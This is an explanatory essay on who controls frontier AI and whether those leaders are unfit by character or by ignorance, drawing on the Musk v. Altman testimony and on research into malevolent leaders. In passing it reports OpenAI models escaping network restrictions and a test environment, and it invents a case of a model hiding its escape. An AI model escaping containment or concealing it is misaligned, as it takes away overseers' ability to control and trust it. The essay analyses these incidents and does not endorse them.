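# Unfit leaders and control over AI: character, knowledge, institutions and luck

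## Who holds power over AI, and what the charge against them says

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A few people run or control these companies, and a few others, in Washington, Beijing and Brussels, decide what the law requires of them.

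Critics charge that some of these people are unfit for the job. Some critics object to their character. After the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, asked in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*: "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" He said the motive was power. Other critics worry more about competence, and suspect that a president or chief executive may not understand what the systems can do.

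### Who decides what

Five decisions matter most: starting a large training run (using a lot of computing power to build or improve a model), releasing a model, pausing work, selling to a military, and writing or blocking a law.

No federal law in the United States requires a company to get permission before it trains a model, so the company decides whether to start. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required a safety review before a model could advance at each stage from training to release, but OpenAI wrote that rule and can change it.

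OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how they decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and may decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review what management has done. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that an agreement with California's attorney general also lets the committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has been rewriting it since the summer of 2026, but in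 November Stokel-Walker wrote that Altman or his designee still made the final decision.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether its plans for developing and deploying models go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can appoint most of the directors, normally hear of the decision afterwards. The assessment needs approval from both bodies only when the company's case rests heavily on the argument that rival models already pose much of the danger. Assessments come out every three to six months, not with every model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no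 explicit requirement that management defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee, which had two members as of October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

At Google, Meta and xAI, it is easier to trace who answers to whom than how a release decision is made. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's models, answers to Google's chief executive. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes in its parent company. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta and controls a majority of its votes. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive. A recent stock-market listing concentrated power over SpaceX in his hands, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

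Pausing has so far been the companies' own choice too. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and then delayed the release of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described both as the company's decisions. The training halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, and followed an incident in which a model in training had got past network restrictions. A long pause is harder, because rivals may carry on. Anthropic gave up its earlier pledge to stop if its models outpaced its safety research, and its chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic still commits to a delay when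 it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

A military sale needs the agreement of both the company and the defense department, which answers to the president. Management ordinarily decides for the company, and at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts against the safety policy. A headline linked from Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* refers to a "Pentagon blacklist" of Anthropic and to a new agreement between the company and the GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's civilian purchasing. One headline is weak evidence, but if it is right, one part of the government shut Anthropic out while another bought from it.

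Governments also hold power over AI through the law. In the United States, Congress passes bills and the president signs or vetoes them. The House speaker and the committee chairs often block bills earlier, since they largely control what comes to a vote. President Donald Trump has dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. States can act without him, and California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to that law and the European Union's.

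In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the ministers of the member states adopt them. The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and can fine a company and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act leaves military uses to the member states. In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the direction. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, requires a company to pass a security assessment and complete a registration before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. The United States has no equivalent federal requirement.

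### Three claims inside one charge

The charge that unfit people control AI combines three claims. The first is that some leaders lack ethical restraint, meaning they will harm or endanger other people for their own ends when they could hold back. The second is that some leaders do not understand the technology they command. The third is that the outcome depends on these leaders. Each claim can be true while the others are false. For example, a ruthless chief executive might head a company whose board overrules him on every important decision, and a decent one might approve something disastrous because she misread a test result.

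Psychologists who study the first claim mostly measure traits. Psychopathic traits are a cluster of boldness, callousness and weak restraint. People have them to differing degrees, and the line between "a psychopath" and everyone else is partly a convention that depends on the test. Researchers often study psychopathy together with narcissism (self-importance and a sense of entitlement), Machiavellianism (the calculated use of other people) and sadism (pleasure in others' suffering), and call the four the dark tetrad. "Dark traits" is a broader term that also includes other tendencies to harm or use people, such as spitefulness and vengefulness. "Sociopath" is an everyday word for someone without conscience, not a current clinical diagnosis, and a critic who applies it to a chief executive is making a moral accusation in medical-sounding language. People with dark traits can also have sincere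 convictions. A person can believe in a cause and still treat the people around them ruthlessly, so a leader's stated ideals are weak evidence of whether they have these traits.

Assessing the claim that outcomes depend on leaders requires two more terms. The leader effect is the part of a difference in outcomes that is due to who was in charge rather than to circumstances or chance. Discretion is how far a leader can act on their own judgment before someone else can stop them. A leader can have a lot of discretion and still make little difference to outcomes. For example, OpenAI's chief executive has a good deal of discretion over releases, since he can overrule his advisers and only the board or its committee can then stop him. But if investors and rivals would have pushed anyone in his job to release the same models in the same months, the leader effect on release dates is close to zero.

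The right response to an unfit leader depends on the defect, as four invented cases illustrate. Suppose that, a week before launch, testers find that a new model escapes its test environment and conceals the escape in about one trial in fifty.

Ana, the chief executive, is restrained and understands the finding, so she delays. Nothing about her needs to change, but a competitor may take her customers during the delay, and her successor may not be like her.

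Ben is just as decent as Ana, but he reads the finding as a 98 percent pass rate and launches. He would have waited had he understood it. Information would have helped, either from a technical adviser with direct access to him or from an outside tester who explained in plain words what the two percent consists of. Threats would achieve little, because Ben doesn't know he is doing anything wrong.

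Carla understands the risks but launches anyway to beat a rival to market. A better briefing would not help, and might teach her what to hide. One remedy is selection, or control over who becomes leader, which would have kept her out of the post. Another is sanction, which means controlling leaders in office through reward, punishment or removal. If she already leads the company and does not fear dismissal, it needs a check, meaning a person or body with the information, authority and independence to stop or reverse her decision.

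Dev neither understands the finding nor cares about it. If someone explained it to him, he would be like Carla, who understands it but doesn't care. So the check has to be in place before anyone explains the finding to Dev, and it cannot rely on him for information.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not meet the demanding definition of a check. It has the information, but it is only an adviser, because it has no authority to stop a release and the people it advises appoint its members. The Safety and Security Committee does have the authority to stop a release.

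Suppose Ben's launch goes well because his customers happen never to give the model the kind of task on which it escapes. That is luck, meaning a good outcome that no check secured and that could easily have gone differently. A year later, neither Ana's company nor Ben's has had a disaster, and the two records look much the same from outside.

### Diagnosis at a distance

Nobody could establish from Carla's public interviews and posts that she is a psychopath, though a colleague might well call her one. The nearest official diagnosis, antisocial personality disorder, requires a pattern of behavior that goes back to adolescence, with signs of serious misconduct before the age of 15, and a clinician has to rule out other explanations. For the best-known measure of psychopathy, Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, a trained rater normally scores 20 items from a long interview and the person's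 records. Public appearances are a poor substitute for the interview or the records, and a chief executive is partly performing in them.

The American Psychiatric Association's rule on commenting about public figures' mental health grew out of the 1964 presidential election. *Fact* magazine surveyed psychiatrists on whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was fit for office. Of the 2,417 who answered, 1,189 said he was unfit, and Goldwater later won a defamation suit against the magazine, according to the association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule*. Some psychiatrists had explained their verdict in writing without ever having examined him. The association responded in 1973 with the Goldwater Rule, according to Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*. Members may not give a professional opinion on a public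 figure's mental health unless they have examined the person and have authorization to speak. This also applies to saying that a politician has no mental disorder. Members may still explain psychiatric questions in general, and the rule does not bind other professions, which may set their own standards, as PsychiatryOnline noted.

The rule has critics within psychiatry. Claire Pouncey, a psychiatrist in Philadelphia, called it closer to etiquette than to an enforceable moral principle, and argued that it becomes unethical itself when it silences psychiatrists (Psychiatric News, 2017). She may be right about cases in which a psychiatrist knows something that voters need to hear. This dispute matters less for the charge against AI leaders, because a board or a legislature mainly needs to know what a leader has done and is likely to do again.

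Sworn testimony, emails from the time, broken commitments and independent accounts from several people can often establish that a leader misled a board or overrode a safety review. A pattern of conduct over years and in different settings is a better basis for a forecast than one bad week. OpenAI's directors made a charge about conduct in 2023 when they dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days.

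Motive is harder to establish. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, it "didn't quite meet the bar". A conscientious leader would have done that, but so would a selfish one who feared another scandal like that summer's, when, CBS News reported, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Courts do not always settle what happened, either. The Musk trial made private emails and texts public, but Axios reported that the jurors found the statute of limitations barred the suit, so the trial did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission.

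People hold four competing views of the charge. The first is that bad character at the top is a major danger, because a leader who does not mind harming others has unusually powerful means of doing so today. The second is that ignorance does more damage than malice. The third is that rules and competition matter more than the person, because they push almost any leader toward the same choices. The fourth is that luck is a large part of why disasters have not happened, under good leaders and bad. Supporters of these views disagree about five questions: how common strong psychopathic traits are among leaders, and whether selection can keep such people out; how much depends on any one leader; whether AI raises that dependence by letting leaders act with fewer people's consent; whether anyone can rely on luck; and whether the checks on these leaders, in companies and in governments, have held.

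## The view that bad character at the top is a major danger

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann argue that people with strong dark traits seek power and often get it, that such people have caused some of the worst disasters in history, and that advanced technology could give the next such person larger and longer-lasting influence. Later writers on this subject start from their argument.

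Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" to mean something extreme. They point out that many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's mishaps. They worry about the few who would enjoy watching torture, or would kill old friends to consolidate their power. A chief executive can be thoroughly dishonest and still fall well short of malevolence in this sense.

### Getting power

Althaus and Baumann's main evidence that such people often rise to power is a list of dictators that includes Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot. They add, more tentatively, that people with dark traits might be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Machiavellianism and narcissism often come with a strong desire for power and fame, and a willingness to manipulate people may help in getting them. Political instability probably helps too, because people who are reluctant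 to murder or betray others are at a disadvantage where both are normal ways to get ahead.

The list shows only that some of these people have succeeded. A later essay, *What is malevolence?*, collects mixed psychological evidence on whether such people tend to gain power. In one study, all four traits of the dark tetrad were associated with a stronger motivation to gain power. But the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy is also associated with prison, psychiatric admissions and homelessness, and narcissists often make a good first impression and then lose support as people get to know them. A study of 1,526 people, based on self-reports, found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work.

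So the claim is most plausible for people who are callous and manipulative but can control their impulses. Althaus and Baumann make this point with Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. One group of its items covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and a lack of guilt, and another covers impulsivity, quick anger and a lack of realistic goals. They think that someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because the first person has the self-control to avoid detection. *Reimagining malevolence* similarly argues that very violent people tend to end up in prison or dead, while psychopaths with low impulsivity may do more harm over the years.

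Researchers know little about psychopathic leaders, since they have mostly studied psychopathy in prisoners. The argument that the most dangerous people seem charming and selfless is also hard to test, because if it is true, neither a good reputation nor a bad one clears a leader. Using the argument fairly requires saying in advance what would count in a leader's favor. The best evidence seems to be conduct against his own interests, such as giving up power he could have kept or giving outsiders information they could use against him.

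### The record of the dictators

Stalin and Hitler illustrate the claim about harm. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler had a film made of the hangings of the men who plotted against him in 1944, and his minister Albert Speer said that Hitler watched it again and again.

Althaus and Baumann start with leaders who did enormous harm and then look at their personalities, which can't show whether dark traits make such harm more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a century produced 100 dictators, that five of them committed mass murder, and that four of those five had strong dark traits. If 80 of the 100 had such traits, then 4 of those 80 committed mass murder and so did 1 of the other 20. The rate is 5 percent in both groups, so the traits made no difference. If only 20 of the 100 had the traits, the rates are 20 percent with them and about 1 percent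 without. In both cases, four of the five worst dictators had dark traits. To tell the cases apart, someone would also have to assess the dictators who didn't commit mass murder, many of whom are little remembered.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge part of this problem. They say that correlation is not causation, and that historians may notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm but overlook it in leaders who did good. They also concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered more than leaders' personalities. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* later examined the danger from such ideologies separately.

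The better evidence for this view comes from comparing leaders in similar positions. Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. Kemal Atatürk in Turkey and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore led fairly autocratic systems but enacted relatively beneficial policies. These comparisons are stronger evidence than a list of tyrants because they hold ideology or the type of regime roughly constant. Other conditions still differed. Khrushchev's colleagues, for example, had lived through Stalin's terror and did not want another Stalin, and they removed him from office in 1964.

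Some of the violence also has an explanation that doesn't depend on personality. A dictator who fears a coup has a reason to purge his generals, especially if his predecessors died because they didn't purge theirs. This could account for many of the killings of officers and rivals, but not for the deaths of millions of peasants who were in no position to stage a coup. A leader's character or ideology plays a larger part in explaining those deaths.

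A few ruthless leaders were also cautious. Francisco Franco's regime executed tens of thousands of opponents, but he kept Spain from formally entering the Second World War. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but his forces did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city, and he lifted the blockade the next year. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent leaders to be reckless in a crisis, which doesn't fit these cases well, and they cite research that links psychopathy to extreme risk-taking. They also think the most dangerous malevolent people have good impulse control. Both could be true, since a person can take a large risk deliberately, but we can't learn much from studies of impulsive people about how a patient person would act in a nuclear standoff.

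### What advanced technology would add

Much of the argument about technology concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Althaus and Baumann describe several dangers. A leader who likes risk is more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions, which could cause an accident. Malevolent people are also probably more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, and an AI system might pick up those habits from them, which could make conflicts escalate. The worst danger is permanent rule, because a dictator whose AI reliably obeyed him might never lose power, and might not die either if technology also let him copy his mind onto a computer.

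A ruthless leader who wants to survive has good reason to delay a model that might escape his control, so his caution would help prevent an accident. He has no such reason to hold back a model that obeys him, and he could use it to make his rule permanent. A merely careless leader might cause a catastrophe, but he has no particular wish to rule permanently. A leader's character may therefore matter most if engineers succeed in making advanced AI obedient.

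Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that this is speculative. They list broader ways malevolent leaders could make the future worse, including political extremism, great power war and corruption, but call the evidence for these links "fairly weak". They also think that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, rates work on the problem "sometimes recommended", below the organization's top priorities. It says that the size of the problem compared with others is unclear and that very little work exists on it.

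*What is malevolence?* gives two reasons to worry about who will control transformative AI. The first is that even if these people are no more malevolent than the general population, there is a real risk that one of them will behave malevolently. The second is that they are probably more malevolent than the general population, because dark traits help people gain and keep power. The first reason is more secure, since it does not depend on evidence that callous people get promoted. The essay puts the share of people who meet the criteria for psychopathy at 2 percent or more. If ten people chosen at random from the population controlled the most advanced AI, a rate of 2 percent would give about an 18 percent chance that at least one of them met the criteria.

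Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, said that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, will very probably be good at handling power. He was answering lawyers' questions under oath in October 2025, before the trial of Musk's lawsuit, and part of the record is online as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He compared choosing that person to choosing between politicians, and thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job. Being good at handling power is not the same as being callous, but Sutskever had worked closely with Altman and Musk, who both wanted to run OpenAI in its early years, and he gave evidence about both of them.

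### The testimony against Altman

The trial took place in a federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the company's nonprofit purpose to enrich themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men and to make OpenAI and its backer Microsoft pay $150 billion to the nonprofit. Altman's honesty was central to Musk's case. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses while questioning Altman, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others.

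Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He set out this evidence in a 52-page memo in 2023, at the request of OpenAI's independent directors. He also accused Altman of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. In his deposition, he said he thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He did not send Altman the memo, because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

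Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman that November, testified that there had been "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said the board had acted on a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to the board's oversight.

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. When a lawyer asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." She also said that he had undermined her work. In September 2022 she had complained in a private memo to him that his "constant panic" about projects and people caused chaos. She wrote it while she still worked for him and long before the lawsuit, so she was probably not trying to damage him in public. But the passages that The Standard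 quoted describe a chaotic manager, which is a much milder charge than lying.

In April, shortly before the trial, the New Yorker had published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they reported that people close to Altman had privately doubted whether they could trust him with the company or the technology. Sutskever and Dario Amodei were among the OpenAI staff who had compiled memos about alleged deceptions, and some directors took the memos as proof that Altman was unfit for that responsibility. Amodei is an additional accuser, but Sutskever's allegations should be counted only once, since he made them both in court and in the memos the magazine described.

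The eight witnesses were not independent sources, either. Sutskever said in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. She also passed on to him a claim about Altman's earlier career that came from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not speak to several other people named in the memo who could have confirmed or denied parts of it. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had accused Altman of lying to Murati over a safety review, but later realized that he knew Altman's position on the review only secondhand. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Toner described Sutskever's concerns as a starting point for the board's decision, so if Murati misunderstood something in 2023, Sutskever could have passed her mistake on to the directors.

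Some of the evidence was firsthand, though. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Toner sat on the board that Altman allegedly resisted, and Murati worked under him.

### The defense and the witnesses' interests

Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He said he had not been trying to deceive the board, that there had been "misunderstandings", and that he was not aware of some of the specific accusations, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Misunderstanding could explain some of the episodes. A chief executive who tells two colleagues conflicting things may be lying to one of them, but he may also have changed his mind between conversations, or he may dislike confrontation and tend to agree with whoever is in the room. That tendency is a real fault in a leader,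 but a different fault from lying.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Altman could have been honest with Achiam but not with Murati, so this does not contradict her, but it counts against the idea that Altman deceives everyone around him. Documents at the trial showed that Altman had billions of dollars of investments in companies that worked with OpenAI. Altman said that he generally recused himself where there might be a conflict of interest, and Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about these conflicts. Taylor joined the board after Altman's return, so he is a better witness on how Altman has treated the present board than on what the previous directors knew. OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's team had resorted to "character assassination" because it could not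 prove its claims.

Sutskever supported Altman's return after the firing but did not retract his criticism of him. He said that he regretted his part in the firing, signed the letter in which most of the company's employees asked for Altman's return, and voted to reinstate him. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, and in court in 2026 he still said that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal". He also criticized the board's process, which he called "rushed", and blamed the directors' inexperience. The employees' letter shows that the staff wanted Altman back, but many of them would never have seen how he dealt with the directors, and their own jobs were at risk if the company collapsed.

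Several of the accusers compete with Altman. Musk owns a rival AI business, and OpenAI says he sued to hurt a competitor. Sutskever now has a company, Safe Superintelligence, Murati has founded an AI company, and Amodei runs Anthropic. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about a proposal, made on the weekend after the firing, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the director who most supported the proposal. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach, and he opposed the idea.

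These interests are a reason to look for corroboration, but not to dismiss the testimony. Sutskever wrote his memo before he had a company of his own. He also had a lot to lose from helping Musk. Reuters reported that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. The defense witnesses were no more neutral, since Achiam worked at OpenAI and Taylor chaired its board.

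### Musk and control of OpenAI

OpenAI's side challenged Musk's character in return, saying he had wanted the company for himself. Altman testified that his co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and that Musk said it should maybe pass to his children. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment". He said Musk trusted only himself to make the right decisions when they were not obvious to others, and had repeatedly tried to have Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI. Sutskever said he had admired Musk early on, but that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

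Two witnesses therefore agree that Musk sought control, and only one of them was his opponent in the case. But seeking control isn't dishonest, and people who fund a business commonly want the final say. Musk provided most of OpenAI's early funding. By his own account, he was the one misled. He testified that he knew about early discussions of a for-profit company but that Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

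The remark about the children, if Altman remembered it correctly, is the closest thing in this testimony to the lasting personal control that Althaus and Baumann fear. But it is weak evidence, because the remark was a tentative answer to a hypothetical question and the account comes from an opponent. Altman also testified that he and his co-founders thought no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. That principle applies to him too, because OpenAI's rules leave release decisions largely to him.

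### Conduct and personality

The testimony is good evidence that several senior people at OpenAI stopped trusting Altman, and that they had specific complaints at the time. It is weaker evidence that he told any particular lie. To establish that, a court would need to know what Altman said, what he knew when he said it, and whether he meant to mislead. The jury didn't decide those questions, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

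The testimony can't establish that Altman or Musk has a personality disorder. Lying and manipulation are only a small part of Hare's checklist. A witness who says that a man misled her about a meeting usually can't say whether he felt guilty afterwards, or how he behaved as a teenager. Many people without unusual personalities also lie at work. Nobody knows the real rates, but as a made-up example, suppose that 40 of 1,000 chief executives have strong psychopathic traits, and that colleagues accuse 80 percent of those 40, and 10 percent of the other 960, of repeated lying. Colleagues would then accuse 32 executives with strong traits and 96 without them, so three out of four of the accused would not have the traits, even if every accusation were true.

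A critic who calls either man a sociopath on this evidence is therefore claiming to know much more than the witnesses did. Toner spoke about candor and Sutskever about lying, while Altman described a man who trusted only himself. None of these is a claim that someone lacks a conscience. Althaus and Baumann warn that people are too eager to see political opponents as malevolent and too slow to notice the misdeeds of their own side, and business rivals may judge each other the same way. *What is malevolence?* also warns against the opposite mistake of refusing to consider that someone might have strong dark traits because the idea seems unkind. It recommends thinking in probabilities. For example, a director could put the chance that a chief executive has such traits at 30 percent and watch him more closely, without passing a permanent verdict on him.

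Even if every allegation in Sutskever's memo were true, Altman would not resemble the people Althaus and Baumann had in mind, who torture their enemies and kill their friends. Comparing him with Hitler and Stalin therefore does not help in judging him. But a chief executive would not have to be so extreme to cause an accident with a dangerous model. Misleading the directors about a failed safety test would be enough, and the board's accusation against Altman in 2023 was roughly that he had misled them.

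## The view that ignorance is the greater problem

People who worry more about ignorance than about character think that leaders like Ben, the fictional chief executive who was decent but misread a test result, are far more common than ruthless ones and can do as much harm. Even Althaus and Baumann partly agree, since they count incompetence among the main causes of the world's biggest problems.

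The loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986 is a well-known example. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the warning. Those officials would probably have delayed the launch had they known. But managers below them did know and went ahead, so ignorance explains only part of the disaster.

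Ignorance might do more damage overall than ruthlessness because it is more common, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose 100 people hold posts in which they could approve a dangerous model. Four are ruthless, and each has a 20 percent chance of approving it. Sixty are decent but don't understand the danger, and each has a 5 percent chance. On average, the ruthless leaders would give 0.8 dangerous approvals and the uninformed ones would give three. Ruthless leaders could still do more harm in total if they did more damage each time. Someone who used obedient AI to stay in power for life might do more harm than a long series of careless launches. Keeping power that way is also deliberate, so the argument from numbers works better for accidents and bad laws than for dictatorships. Ignorance still helps a would-be dictator, though, because directors and legislators who don't understand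 what he is doing are unlikely to stop him.

Leaders may not know how AI systems work, how fast they are changing, or what AI companies have seen in private. A good course could teach a minister how a model works, but it would soon be out of date on what models can do, and it couldn't cover incidents that companies had kept private.

### What legislators know

DeFranco and Biersmith (2024) write in *Assessing the State of AI Policy* that most policymakers lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a new AI technology is safe, and so must depend on experts. That is plausible, but they don't measure it. Surveys of politicians provide some figures, though these mostly record how much politicians think they know.

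In May 2023 the polling firm YouGov questioned 108 members of the British House of Commons for Appraise, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. Only 23 percent felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). With so few respondents, the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower. The survey also predates the 2024 election, which replaced about half of the House. The MPs did not expect regulators to make up for this lack of understanding. Verdict reported that 69 percent lacked confidence in regulators, and that fewer than one in ten thought existing regulators had the necessary skills.

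Some members of the US Congress rated their own knowledge of AI out of ten in Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*. Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself about 1.5 and Representative Nancy Mace eight or nine. Representative Jared Moskowitz gave no number but said he didn't think anyone in Congress was an AI expert. These ratings reflect confidence as well as knowledge, so Lummis might know more than Mace.

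Surveys of state and local politicians are larger, but they mainly measure opinions. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices (about 2 percent) answered. Of these, 65 percent thought it was better to start regulating AI then than to wait. People who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are, so the other 98 percent may well know less. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 on the effects they expected from AI and the rules they favored. In March 2026, 40 members of Ohio's 132-seat legislature answered an anonymous poll. Most used AI in their work, but they had not settled how the law should treat it, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure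 how to regulate it* (2026). People can use a chatbot every day without learning how it works.

A test of knowledge would need questions with right and wrong answers. One such question is whether a company's engineers can open up a model and find the line of code that makes it break a rule. They can't, because the model's behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and researchers can interpret only some of what those numbers do. A legislator who got this wrong might vote for a law ordering companies to delete that line. A politician's self-rating, whether 1.5 or nine, doesn't show how they would answer.

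Staff do much of the work of understanding a bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said congressional aides increasingly come to him because "my boss wants to do something on AI," with no further instructions, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Some aides now ask chatbots. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that 27 percent of the 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed by the research firm Penta said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. Legislators and aides have also used AI to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). An aide who asks ChatGPT what a senator should ask OpenAI's chief executive is relying on OpenAI for the questions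 as well as the answers. This wouldn't matter much if the chatbot's suggestions were good, but the aides who need them most are the least able to tell whether they are.

### What company directors know

In a McKinsey survey, 66 percent of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, and nearly a third said AI wasn't on the agenda at all, according to Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026).

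Other researchers count the directors whose biographies mention AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of directors with AI expertise at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from 1.5 percent in 2021 to 2.7 percent in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, the share of these companies that named AI as a risk rose from 12 to 83 percent, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). But Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026) puts the share of outside directors with an "AI skill" at 17 percent in June 2026. Its data come from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders. ISS counts any director whose company reports that they have earlier experience with AI, machine learning or a related topic.

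A real increase from 2.7 to 17 percent in about a year is hard to believe, especially since 62 percent of the directors with an AI skill had joined their boards by 2022. The two counts must be based on very different standards. Counts of companies have the same problem.
According to a report that Axios cites, 13 percent of the S&P 500 have at least one director with AI expertise, but according to Morgan Stanley, 68 percent do.

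Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, in *Enhancing AI Governance*, applied a stricter standard. They studied 14,528 directors at 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries between the end of 2021 and June 2025, and found that 286 of them, or 2 percent, had professional or academic experience directly relevant to AI. By the end of the period, a quarter of the boards had such an expert, but only 14 percent had one who was also well placed to use the expertise. To count as well placed, the expert had to be independent of management and of any controlling owner, sit on fewer than four boards, have a financial stake in the company's success, and hold a real role on the board, such as a committee seat. Experts most often lacked such a role. The financial stake is an odd requirement for a frontier AI company, where a director who owns shares may have a reason to want a model released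 quickly.

None of these counts measures whether a director could read a safety report and spot what was missing. They also mostly cover companies that use AI, not those that build the most capable models. Dario Amodei was an AI researcher before he ran Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for work with AI. Ignorance of how the systems work therefore explains bad decisions by legislators and outside directors better than it explains those by the people who run frontier AI companies.

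### The Office of Technology Assessment

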